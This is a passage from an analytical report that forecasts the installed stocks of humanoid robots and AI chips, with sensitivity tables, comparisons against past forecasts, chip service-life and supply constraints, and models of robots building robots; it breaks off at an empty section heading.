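The same method can give a rough band for humanoids, with the ceiling allowed to vary:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the end of 2030 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 million | Sales stay near 60,000 a year; IDC's forecast; Bank of America's forecast |
| Yearly growth far below the ceiling | 30% | 50% | 75% | Slower periods for wind and solar; smartphones; battery electric cars |
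| Ceiling | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion | UBS's and Morgan Stanley's stocks for 2050; Bank of America's for 2060 |
| Service life | 5 years | 8 years | 12 years | Agility's cost model; an intermediate value; the IFR's rule for industrial robots |

The growth rates come from past technologies, but the ceilings come from the forecasts themselves because no past product provides one for humanoids. Starting in 2030 takes account of the current boom without assuming that it continues. With the middle starting stock, the lowest growth rate would make sales fall in 2031, as might happen if makers had produced more than buyers wanted.

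The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. On the middle path, 55 million humanoids are in use in 2040, 769 million in 2050 and 995 million in 2060 (own calculation):

| Input varied | In use in 2040 | In use in 2050 | In use in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 17 to 147 million | 499 to 909 million | 983 to 998 million |
| Growth | 14 to 212 million | 160 to 986 million | 724 million to 1 billion |
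| Ceiling | 48 to 57 million | 275 million to 1.6 billion | 300 million to 3 billion |

Growth widens the forecast range most in 2040, when the high result is nearly 16 times the low one. The ceiling hardly matters then, but it accounts for almost all the uncertainty by 2060. In 2050 the two matter about equally, with growth changing the result 6.2-fold and the ceiling 5.7-fold. Forecasters have settled on 2050, so they need to estimate both correctly.

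Service life affects how many robots makers must build but not these stocks, because the curves already describe robots in use. On the middle path, makers would have to build 88 million robots in 2050 if the robots last 12 years and 179 million if they last five. The ceiling affects production more than service life does. With an eight-year life, production in 2050 ranges from 36 million to 344 million robots, depending on the ceiling (own calculation).

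Combining three values each for starting stock, growth and ceiling gives 27 paths. If each middle value gets half the weight and each outer value a quarter, the middle half of the results for 2050 runs from about 275 million to 960 million (own calculation). The UBS forecast of 300 million and the Morgan Stanley forecast of 1 billion are close to the two ends of that range. Only two of the 27 paths, with a combined weight of 5%, reach Bank of America's forecast of 300 million for 2040, and both use the highest starting stock and growth rate.

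These weights are judgements, and the inputs are not really independent. More capable robots would probably spread faster and have a higher ceiling, which would make very low and very high results more likely. The band also leaves out failure, because every path keeps growing towards at least 300 million robots. With these weights, the chance of 900 million or more robots in 2050 is 34%. If humanoids had a 50% chance of stalling at a much lower level, that figure would fall to 17% (own calculation).

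### Earlier forecasts and their outcomes

Past forecasts of installed bases have been both too high and too low. In 2011 the network equipment maker Cisco predicted that 50 billion devices would be connected to the internet by 2020, up from 12.5 billion in 2010. The research firm IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion active connected devices in 2020, including phones and computers. Ericsson made the same prediction as Cisco in 2010 but lowered its forecast well before 2020, to 28 billion for 2021.

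Forecasts for driverless cars missed by far more. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Waymo, Google's sister company, which had opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that October, had several hundred cars.

Some of these forecasts are hard to score because of their definitions. Business Insider's research arm predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, but counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver. Cars with ordinary driver-assistance systems may well have met that forecast, although almost none of them could drive themselves. A forecast of "humanoids" that includes small entertainment robots could be met in the same way.

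Forecasts have also been too low, and solar power is the best-known case. In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Souyris and colleagues report about 2,400 GW at the end of 2025, including 511 GW added that year.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast (own calculation) |
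|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, connected devices in 2020 | 50 billion | About 22 billion | 0.4 |
| Musk, Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Over 1 million | None | 0 |
| International Energy Agency, solar capacity in 2030 | 244 GW | About 2,400 GW by 2025 | 10, five years early |

The agency's solar forecast was wrong mostly because its growth rate was too low. It required growth of about 12% a year, while capacity grew about 34% a year from 2009 to 2025 (own calculation). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that experts and professional outlooks generally expected solar deployment to slow, for reasons such as intermittent output and the difficulty of storing energy. The paper instead extrapolated growth of 32% a year up to 2025.

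The experts were right that growth would slow, but they expected far too sharp a slowdown. Continuous growth of 32% a year from 244 GW in 2016 would have produced about 5,000 GW by the end of 2025, twice the actual capacity. The agency's path would have given about 140 GW in 2025, a seventeenth of the actual capacity (own calculation). Simple extrapolation was therefore much closer, though its error would have kept growing.

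The three cases don't justify adjusting every forecast in one direction. Solar panels already produced useful electricity, and every fall in price opened new markets. Robotaxis couldn't carry paying passengers without a driver until the software worked, so neither cheap cars nor large factories could make the forecast come true. Humanoids need both cheaper hardware and software that works. Solar may turn out to be the better comparison if useful autonomy arrives soon, but otherwise low prices won't be enough.

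### What revised robot forecasts show

Forecasters have recently been raising their near-term forecasts for humanoids. Chen reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 14,000 to 28,000 in January and to 50,000 in June, when it also raised its 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000.

Morgan Stanley's last revision hardly changed the implied growth rate for 2026 to 2030, which went from 75% to 73% a year. The revision in effect moved the same curve forward by about a year (own calculation).

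Such a shift has little effect on a market that is nearly full by 2050. On the logistic path to Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots, with a ceiling of 1.1 billion, starting a year earlier adds about 3% to the 2050 stock (own calculation). The bank kept its forecast of a billion robots in 2050 when it raised the market's expected value in May.

Bank of America's revisions follow a similar pattern. In 2025 Bank of America Institute forecast 1 million shipments in 2030, up from an earlier 400,000. In 2026 it raised that forecast to 1.2 million but left its forecasts of 10 million shipments in 2035 and 3 billion robots in 2060 unchanged. The implied growth in shipments from 2030 to 2035 therefore fell from 58% to 53% a year (own calculation).

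Wallstreetcn's account of the June forecast cites commercial orders, government support and parts suppliers' expansion plans as reasons for the revision. One of the orders, worth 6.8 billion yuan, came from State Grid, China's national electricity network company. It covered 500 humanoids, 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 quadrupeds, so humanoids made up only 6% of the machines (own calculation). Morgan Stanley also expects about 70% of China's humanoid shipments in 2026 to be half-size models, whose sales are weak evidence of how many full-size machines factories or households will eventually want.

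Developers can grow more optimistic about the long term while missing their near-term targets. Between 2021 and 2023, the electrolyser capacity they planned for 2030 rose from 161 to 422 GW, according to Odenweller and Ueckerdt. Yet they finished on time only 6% of the capacity due in 2022 and 7% of that due in 2023. Humanoid makers are doing much better against expectations. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, already more than the 14,000 that Morgan Stanley first expected from China for the whole year.

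The revisions are therefore evidence that the industry is growing faster than analysts expected. They make the lowest starting stock in the band less likely, and so also the lowest results for 2040. Further increases could follow, since forecasters who underestimate a boom often raise their figures in steps. But The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) notes that a forecast doubled twice in six months can fall just as fast. It also counts more than 150 companies competing in a Chinese market that took only about 14,000 robots in 2025.

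Even a correct forecast for 2030 would leave most of the uncertainty about 2050 unresolved. If 3 million humanoids were in use at the end of 2030, and growth and the ceiling could still fall anywhere in their stated ranges, the stock in 2050 could be anywhere from about 200 million to 3 billion (own calculation). To narrow that range, forecasters would need evidence on how growth slows as the market gets larger and on whether the first customers buy more robots after using them.

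## Applying the checks to AI chips

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. Makers sell millions of them a year, so forecasters have a much longer sales record than they do for humanoids. The same checks apply, except that analysts count computing power instead of chips, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one.

### Why a count of chips misleads

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, counts as 0.15.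 A million TPUv7s have about 15 times the computing power of a million H20s (own calculation).

The stock identity used for robots needs a weight for each model of chip:

C(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × [Fᵢ(t) × sᵢ(0) + Fᵢ(t−1) × sᵢ(1) + Fᵢ(t−2) × sᵢ(2) + …]

C(t) is the installed computing power, wᵢ is the computing power of one chip of model i in H100e, Fᵢ is the number of those chips shipped each year, and sᵢ is their survival curve.

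Weighting chips by computing power changes the growth rate as well as the total. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, because newer models made up more of the shipments.

A forecast of computing power also needs to name its unit, because measured growth depends on how chips are weighted. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when counted in 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold on an index of how well chips run AI agents, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI considers the H100e most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the limit.

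### How much computing power there is

By the end of 2025, makers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s (20 million H100e), three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips sold was coincidentally also about 20 million. Some of this computing power was not yet in use because operators need time to install new chips. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million.

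The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The tripling of the total in 2025 implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would be just over 50 million by the end of that year (own calculation).

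These are estimates, because most chip companies don't disclose how many they sell. Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and revisions can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 a disclosure from Amazon led the researchers to cut their estimate for its Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million.

The database doesn't deduct retired chips, so its "stock" is the total ever sold. The researchers argue that retirements have little effect while sales are growing this fast.

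### Who owns it and who uses it

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. But owners and users often differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the largest developers were using in December 2025:

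| Developer | Median estimate, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation (own calculation). Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other kinds of AI.

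One developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would reach 80% in about three years (own calculation). After that, chip production would limit their growth, so a forecast for a single company needs checking against the world total.

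### The dispute over service life

Estimates of an AI chip's lifetime range from one to eight years, partly because people define lifetime differently. Some count the years until the chip fails, others until it becomes too inefficient to be worth running, and others until its owner finishes writing off its cost in the accounts.

Kshirsagar (*Lifespan of AI Chips*, 2025) argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. He cites an unnamed Google architect who thinks that heat and electrical stress destroy heavily used chips in one to two years, or three at most. He also points to obsolescence, since Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100. Companies nevertheless spread the cost of their chips over five to six years.

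The investor Michael Burry made the same criticism in November 2025, estimating that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports the research firm Alpine Macro's reply that better software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that older chips still suit inference (answering users' queries), and that Chinese demand for chips exceeds supply. The firm adds that Google's seven- to eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used.

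That example is hard to reconcile with the architect's claim, although it doesn't show how many of Google's original chips have survived. Compute Law Blog, a weak source on engineering, puts the failure rate implied by Meta's Llama 3 training run at about 9% a year. At that rate, even if no failed chip could be repaired, 75% would work after three years and 57% after six (own calculation). Physical failure alone probably doesn't justify a service life of one to three years.

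Obsolescence is easier to measure for the most demanding work. In March 2025 Epoch AI measured the time from each chip design's release to the last leading model trained on it, counting models that were among the ten largest by training computation when published. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, but this covers only five designs since Nvidia's V100. It also measures the life of the design, so a chip bought three years after release would, at the median, have less than a year left for training the largest models, though it could then run models for customers.

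Evidence from 2026 mostly supports longer chip lifetimes. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May, which gives owners a reason to keep old chips running. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre that opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors that customers were fully using its Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, though Nvidia benefits if buyers believe that chips last.

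Second-hand prices are less informative. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports refurbished A100s listed at about $7,800, while an online commenter put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. These are asking prices for chips in different conditions, so they don't show what a typical buyer pays.

High rental prices may reflect a temporary shortage of chips, which lengthens the service life of old ones. Running an A100 at 400 watts, doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment, would cost about $560 a year in electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kWh (own calculation), so the owner has little reason to switch it off while customers want its output. A shortage of power shortens service life. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so replacing old chips could triple a site's output on the same electricity supply.

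Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that chips typically last three to six years. Four years is a reasonable middle value, but it could be too long if supply catches up with demand.

### When service life matters

The retirement share worked out earlier for robots also applies to computing power. If yearly shipments grow by a constant factor G, it is G^(−L) for a service life of L years. The table compares recent growth with 1.3-fold growth, which is about what constant spending would buy if chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year (own calculation, with constant growth throughout):

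| Service life | Retired share, 2.5-fold growth | Retired share, 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 59% |
| 3 years | 6.4% | 46% |
| 4 years | 2.6% | 35% |
| 6 years | 0.4% | 21% |

At recent growth rates, ignoring retirements introduces much less error than the uncertainty in the sales estimates, unless chips last only a year or two. If spending levelled off, ignoring retirements would seriously overstate the computing power in use.

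Service life affects company accounts much sooner than it affects the installed stock. Suppose spending on chips grows 70% a year, as the large cloud companies' total capital spending has recently. Writing chips off over three years instead of six would raise the yearly depreciation charge by about two thirds. If the chips also lasted three years instead of six, installed computing power would be only 6% lower (own calculation). Burry could therefore be right about profits even though retirements barely affect estimates of the stock.

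### What replacement would cost

If growth stopped and chips lasted four years, owners would have to replace a quarter of their computing power every year. To estimate the cost, we need a price per H100e.

Nvidia earned $111 billion from computing hardware and related products between February and October 2025. World sales of AI chips over almost the same nine months came to about 9.3 million H100e. Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of installed computing power, and applying that share to sales gives roughly $18,000 per H100e (own calculation). This is a market price, and Google pays much less for the chips it designs itself.

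A second estimate includes servers and other computing hardware. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has about 700,000 H100e and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. A McKinsey projection cited by Kshirsagar puts computing hardware at about 60% of AI infrastructure spending, which would be $30,000 per H100e.

The next table uses both prices. For the end of 2026 it assumes 50 million H100e and prices that are lower because chips have become 30% more cost-effective (own calculation):

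| Service life | Share replaced each year | Yearly cost, end-2025 stock | Yearly cost, end-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | $120–200 billion | $230–385 billion |
| 4 years | 25% | $90–150 billion | $175–290 billion |
| 6 years | 17% | $60–100 billion | $115–190 billion |

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If chips last four years, maintaining the computing power in place at the end of the year would take between a sixth and nearly a third of that spending. Burry's $176 billion averages $59 billion a year, close to the low end of the difference in annual replacement cost between three- and six-year lives for the 2025 stock. The comparison is rough because his figure covers only large companies and depends on what they originally paid.

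The bill would fall over time if chips continued to improve, and replacements would also need less electricity. If energy efficiency rose 40% a year, a new chip would use about a quarter as much power as a four-year-old one for the same computation (own calculation).

### Testing Nvidia's forecast for 2030

On the same call in November 2025, Nvidia estimated that the world would be building $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure a year by the end of the decade. Nvidia sells much of that infrastructure, so the forecast deserves an independent check.

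At $50,000 per H100e, including buildings and power equipment, the 13 million sold in 2025 would have cost about $670 billion. Nvidia's forecast is 4.5 to 6 times that. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, that spending would add 220 to 300 million H100e in 2030. Shipments would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year from 2025, well below the recent 2.5-fold (own calculation).

If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, yearly spending would reach $4.7 trillion in 2028 and $17.5 trillion in 2030, about a seventh of present world output (own calculation). If Nvidia's forecast is right, this growth has to slow by about 2028.

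The component test for chips starts with three inputs: advanced logic wafers, from which makers cut the processors; high-bandwidth memory; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimates how much of each the four largest designers used in 2025. The table assumes that computing power per wafer and per dollar of memory rises as fast as computing power per dollar (the third column is an own calculation):

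| Input | Supply in 2025 and AI's share | Needed for AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About 600,000 wafers, over 90% for AI | 4.5 to 6 times AI's 2025 use |
| High-bandwidth memory | About $32 billion, over 90% for AI | About $135–180 billion at 2025 prices |
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million, about 12% for AI | 54% to 72% of the whole 2025 supply |

Packaging and memory had to expand first, because AI already used nearly all of both. Memory was probably the tighter of the two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the chance that its estimate of AI demand exceeds total supply at about 5% for memory and almost zero for packaging. In December 2025 an executive at Micron, one of the three main memory suppliers, called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years.

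Supplies of packaging and memory can probably both grow fast enough for the 2030 forecast, which requires increases of 35% to 43% a year. Packaging capacity and the value of the memory market each nearly doubled in 2025 (own calculations). Part of the increase in the memory market's value may have come from higher prices, so it is weaker evidence of growth in physical output.

Logic wafers constrain AI chips less, because phones and other products use most of them. If those products kept their 2025 volume, total wafer supply would have to rise by 42% to 60% by 2030, or 7% to 10% a year (own calculation). Chipmakers would need additional extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. At 2.5-fold growth, AI alone would need more than three times the 2025 wafer supply by 2030 (own calculation), and lithography would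 become a far more serious limit.

Electricity is a harder constraint. New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power capacity, so it cost about $32 billion per gigawatt (own calculation). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a similar price, $35 billion of financing for a 1 GW project for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly constant, so these prices can also be used for 2030. At these prices, Nvidia's forecast implies 85 to 125 GW of new capacity in one year, enough for 67 to 99 million average American homes (own calculation).

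For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that all the chips it tracked would draw over 10 GW. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that. Broadcom plans more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, which would provide at most about a quarter of what the forecast requires in a single year. About 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022. If that share held, American grids and on-site power plants would have to supply 60 to 90 GW of the new capacity (own calculation).

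Financing is another constraint on Nvidia's forecast. AI capital spending is already almost 1% of world output, and the spending Nvidia forecasts would be 2.5% to 3.3% of present output (own calculation). According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest cloud companies were on track to be spending more on capital projects by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can borrow for a time, but spending of $3 trillion a year can't last unless customers eventually pay at least that much each year. Three trillion dollars is more than 60 times (own calculation) Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was approaching $45 billion in May 2026.

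Memory was the first limit in late 2025, but spending is likely to be the first limit on reaching Nvidia's 2030 forecast. Suppliers have recently expanded packaging and memory faster than the forecast requires, while the largest buyers are already spending almost all of their own cash flow. Electricity is a close second and could become a limit sooner where grid connections are slow. Rapid revenue growth could ease the spending limit. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though no company can sustain that pace for long.

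### The chips inside humanoids

UBS's humanoid forecast includes a market for the chips inside the robots, which makes a further consistency check possible. According to *UBS examines opportunities from humanoid robots for the tech sector*, the bank expects that market to grow from $21 million in 2025 to $177 billion in 2050. Dividing by its sales forecasts gives the following (own calculation):

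| Year | Chip market | Humanoids sold | Chips per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $21 million | 15,000 | $1,400 |
| 2050 | $177 billion | 86 million | $2,060 |

UBS separately lists the chips in a high-end humanoid at about $1,400 in 2025, rising to as much as $2,000 by 2050, which is consistent with its forecasts for robot sales and the chip market. But the bank appears to have calculated the chip market by multiplying robot sales by the chip cost per robot, so this agreement is no evidence that 86 million robots will sell. If sales were half as high, the chip market would be half as large and the figures would still agree.

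UBS's list is for a high-end robot, but the market total holds only if the average robot contains chips worth about as much. Small entertainment models would lower the average.

Chip production is unlikely to prevent UBS's forecast from coming true. At one main processor each, 86 million robots would need 86 million processors, about 7% of the number of smartphones shipped in 2025. The whole $177 billion is a little more than Nvidia's 2025 computing revenue, annualised from the nine months to October (own calculation). Robots would compete with data centres for memory and advanced wafers, but suppliers would have more than twenty years to expand by 2050.

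## What changes if robots build robots

All the production limits discussed so far assume that people build the robots. A robot that could do most manual jobs could also machine parts, assemble other robots and put up factories, so every robot built would add to the labour available for building more. Aircraft, cars and smartphones didn't add to the labour supply in this way, so if a shortage of labour limited those industries' growth, their growth rates are weak evidence of how fast capable robots could multiply.

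### The growth equation

Suppose that each robot in use adds b new robots a year and that robots last L years on average. If the same share of them retires every year, whatever their age, the number in use, N, changes by

dN/dt = (b − 1/L) × N

The stock grows only if bL is greater than 1, which means that an average robot has to build more than one other before it retires. It then doubles every ln 2 ÷ (b − 1/L) years. The table compares robots that each build one robot a year with robots that each need four years to build one (own calculation):

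| Service life | One robot a year (b = 1) | One robot every four years (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Doubles in 9 months | Doubles in 4.6 years |
| 5 years | Doubles in 10 months | Doubles in 14 years |
| 3 years | Doubles in about a year | Halves in 8 years |
| 1 year | Stays constant | Halves in 11 months |

Cutting the service life from ten years to three hardly slows the faster fleet, but it makes the slower one shrink. If every robot lasts exactly L years, fleets grow more quickly, because a growing fleet contains few old robots. The slower fleet with a five-year life would then double in 7.5 years instead of 14, but the threshold stays at bL = 1 (own calculation).

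The value of b depends on the whole supply chain, including mines, power stations and parts factories, and it falls when robots do other work. If each robot could build one robot a year but spent only a fifth of its time doing so, b would be 0.2, and a fleet of robots that last five years would stop growing (own calculation).

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, applies this feedback to the whole physical economy in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. In the second, robots replace those workers, and factories can make more factories without people. In the third, very small machines build almost anything, and the amount of physical labour could double in days or weeks.

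Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from better workers by a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs, then round down. The tripling looks too high. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds that plants at the 90th percentile produce only about 50% more than average from the same inputs. Using that figure instead would give a sixfold rise (own calculation), but only if machinery and materials kept up with the extra labour.

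For the second stage, Forethought estimates in two ways that robots could double about once a year with current physical technology. One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake), so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less. The two-year figure leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years, and wear, which at 10% a year would lengthen it again to 1.8 years (own calculation).

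The other derivation estimates how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. A rapidly growing industry would also need to build new factories quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper AI engineers and managers lower it to about one year. This method deserves less weight, as Forethought agrees, because it values robot labour at today's wages, which would probably fall if robots became plentiful.

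By comparison, the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. That pace reflects how many robots people wanted to buy and could use, so it doesn't rule out a doubling time of one year. However, the note's appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so one year is an optimistic reading of its argument.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. It estimates the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. At the 10% learning rate that Bank of America's cost forecast implies, halving the cost would take six to seven doublings of cumulative production (own calculation), so the acceleration would come later than Forethought expects.

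### Testing the one-year figure

Binder tests the estimate with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. It then calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with present production methods. The rows below are cumulative (doubling times for the last three rows are own calculations):

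| Included in the model | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

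The share of output that is reinvested has the largest effect on doubling time. In a reply to readers of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors concedes that the one-year doubling time assumes all output goes into making more machines. People now consume about 80% of output, and if that continued, doublings would take five times as long.

Binder's rates also apply only after the economy has reorganised around heavy industry. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift. In the model, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time, then about two more to double again. If plants run around the clock, the number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million in four years and hundreds of millions in eight.

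Even with this very fast expansion, the number of robots wouldn't far exceed the banks' forecasts. If full automation arrived at the end of 2031, hundreds of millions of robots would be in use by the end of 2039 (own calculation), which is close to Bank of America's forecast of 300 million humanoids in 2040. Binder also includes many robots that aren't humanoids.

None of this gives a date or probability for full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since his model assumes capable robots from the start.

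### Todd's billion robots a year

Todd reaches a higher figure without relying on robot labour. He suggests that car makers could convert their factories, as they did in the Second World War, and be producing about a billion robots a year in perhaps under five years. His weight-based method gives about 840 million, so rounding to a billion is reasonable, but an estimate based on factory floor space gives only a tenth as many.

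The speed is harder to accept, because going from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to a billion in 2031 would take more than sevenfold growth every year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest wartime case, grew less than fivefold a year. Todd starts from 10,000 humanoids, which requires tenfold growth every year for five years, and he accepts in a discussion with readers that this is more than wartime industry achieved. Without converted car factories, he expects the increase to take 17 years even if output doubles every year.

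Parts production would have to expand almost as fast. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times present supply, so reducer output would have to grow 4.6-fold every year for five years (own calculation). Lithium looks easier. A billion 2 kWh packs would hold about as much energy as all the batteries now made in a year, so doubling lithium output should be roughly enough for a billion robots a year (own calculation). One suggestion in the same discussion is that this many robots would take ten times the world's lithium output.

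Todd's cost arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the learning rate and on maintenance. Annual production doubles about 17 times between 10,000 and a billion robots. His starting cost of $100,000 falls to about $2,500 if each doubling cuts cost by 20%, but only to about $17,000 if the learning rate is 10% (own calculation).

At $10,000, a robot that runs day and night for three years costs 38 cents an hour. Maintenance doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that to become negligible within six years. One reader thinks he allows too little for maintenance, because a car driven 20 hours a day would need about 22 times as much as an average one, or roughly 220% of its price each year. With that much maintenance, the robot would cost about $2.90 an hour (own calculation). That is about a tenth of a $30 American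 hourly wage, but more than the hourly pay of a full-time worker on $5,000 a year. Robots would still be in demand in rich countries, but worldwide demand for a billion a year is less certain.

### When the feedback would begin

Denain and Rivière mostly leave robots building robots out of their production study because the effect would begin only after many capable robots were in use. Their staffing figures suggest another reason to expect a slow start. Assembling a billion humanoids a year would take 4 to 12 million factory workers at the rates they assume, or about 80 million at the staffing level Agility plans for its RoboFab plant. Even 80 million is only about 2% of the world's workers (own calculation), though that excludes workers at parts suppliers and mines.

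People could therefore staff the assembly lines for any of the humanoid forecasts. Todd also doubts that robot workers would make a huge difference at first, because human workers are plentiful, but he expects robots to matter later if hiring becomes difficult. Until then, robots would help mostly by keeping factories running at night and lowering costs. Factors besides labour, such as machines, materials and customers, also limited the historical growth rates, and robot labour would ease those limits only gradually.

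### Power, mines and machine tools

Electricity may be the slowest physical input to expand. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. The estimate is about a month for machine tools but 1.6 years for solar power. An economy running on solar power could double no faster than about every 1.4 years.

Binder thinks solar panels that last one year instead of 25 could generate, in about ten days, the energy used to make them, their storage and a 1,000 km grid. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at commercial scale, so it doesn't help much with forecasts for the 2030s. Building for a shorter life also applies to robots. If a robot lasted three years instead of ten but took a quarter less work to build, and the longer-lived model had b = 1, the switch would raise growth from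 0.9 to 1.0 a year (own calculation).

Minerals should matter less. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that mining makes up such a small share of output, roughly 1%, that growth would barely slow if extraction became much more expensive. He expects only oil to run truly short. Robot motors are more vulnerable to mineral shortages than the average machine, though, because their magnets can need dysprosium, a rare-earth metal. If magnet demand reached five to ten times its present level, miners would have to extract far more of the other rare earths than anyone could use to get enough dysprosium. Binder suggests stockpiling or discarding the surplus, which would raise costs without stopping production.

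Mines are also slow to open. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* says it takes over a decade to get from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. One of the authors replies that a three-year building time doesn't prevent robots from doubling every year, because companies could open eight times as many mines every three years. This reply leaves out exploration, so it works only if companies have already found enough suitable deposits.

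Averages across whole industries can hide a shortage of one machine. In comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggests that advanced chip production will be the main bottleneck. Binder considers this unlikely because chips are a small part of the capital required, but admits he could have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. The precision grinding machines used to make reducers could be one, because only a few companies make them, even though their industry as a whole can grow quickly.

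### Permits and demand

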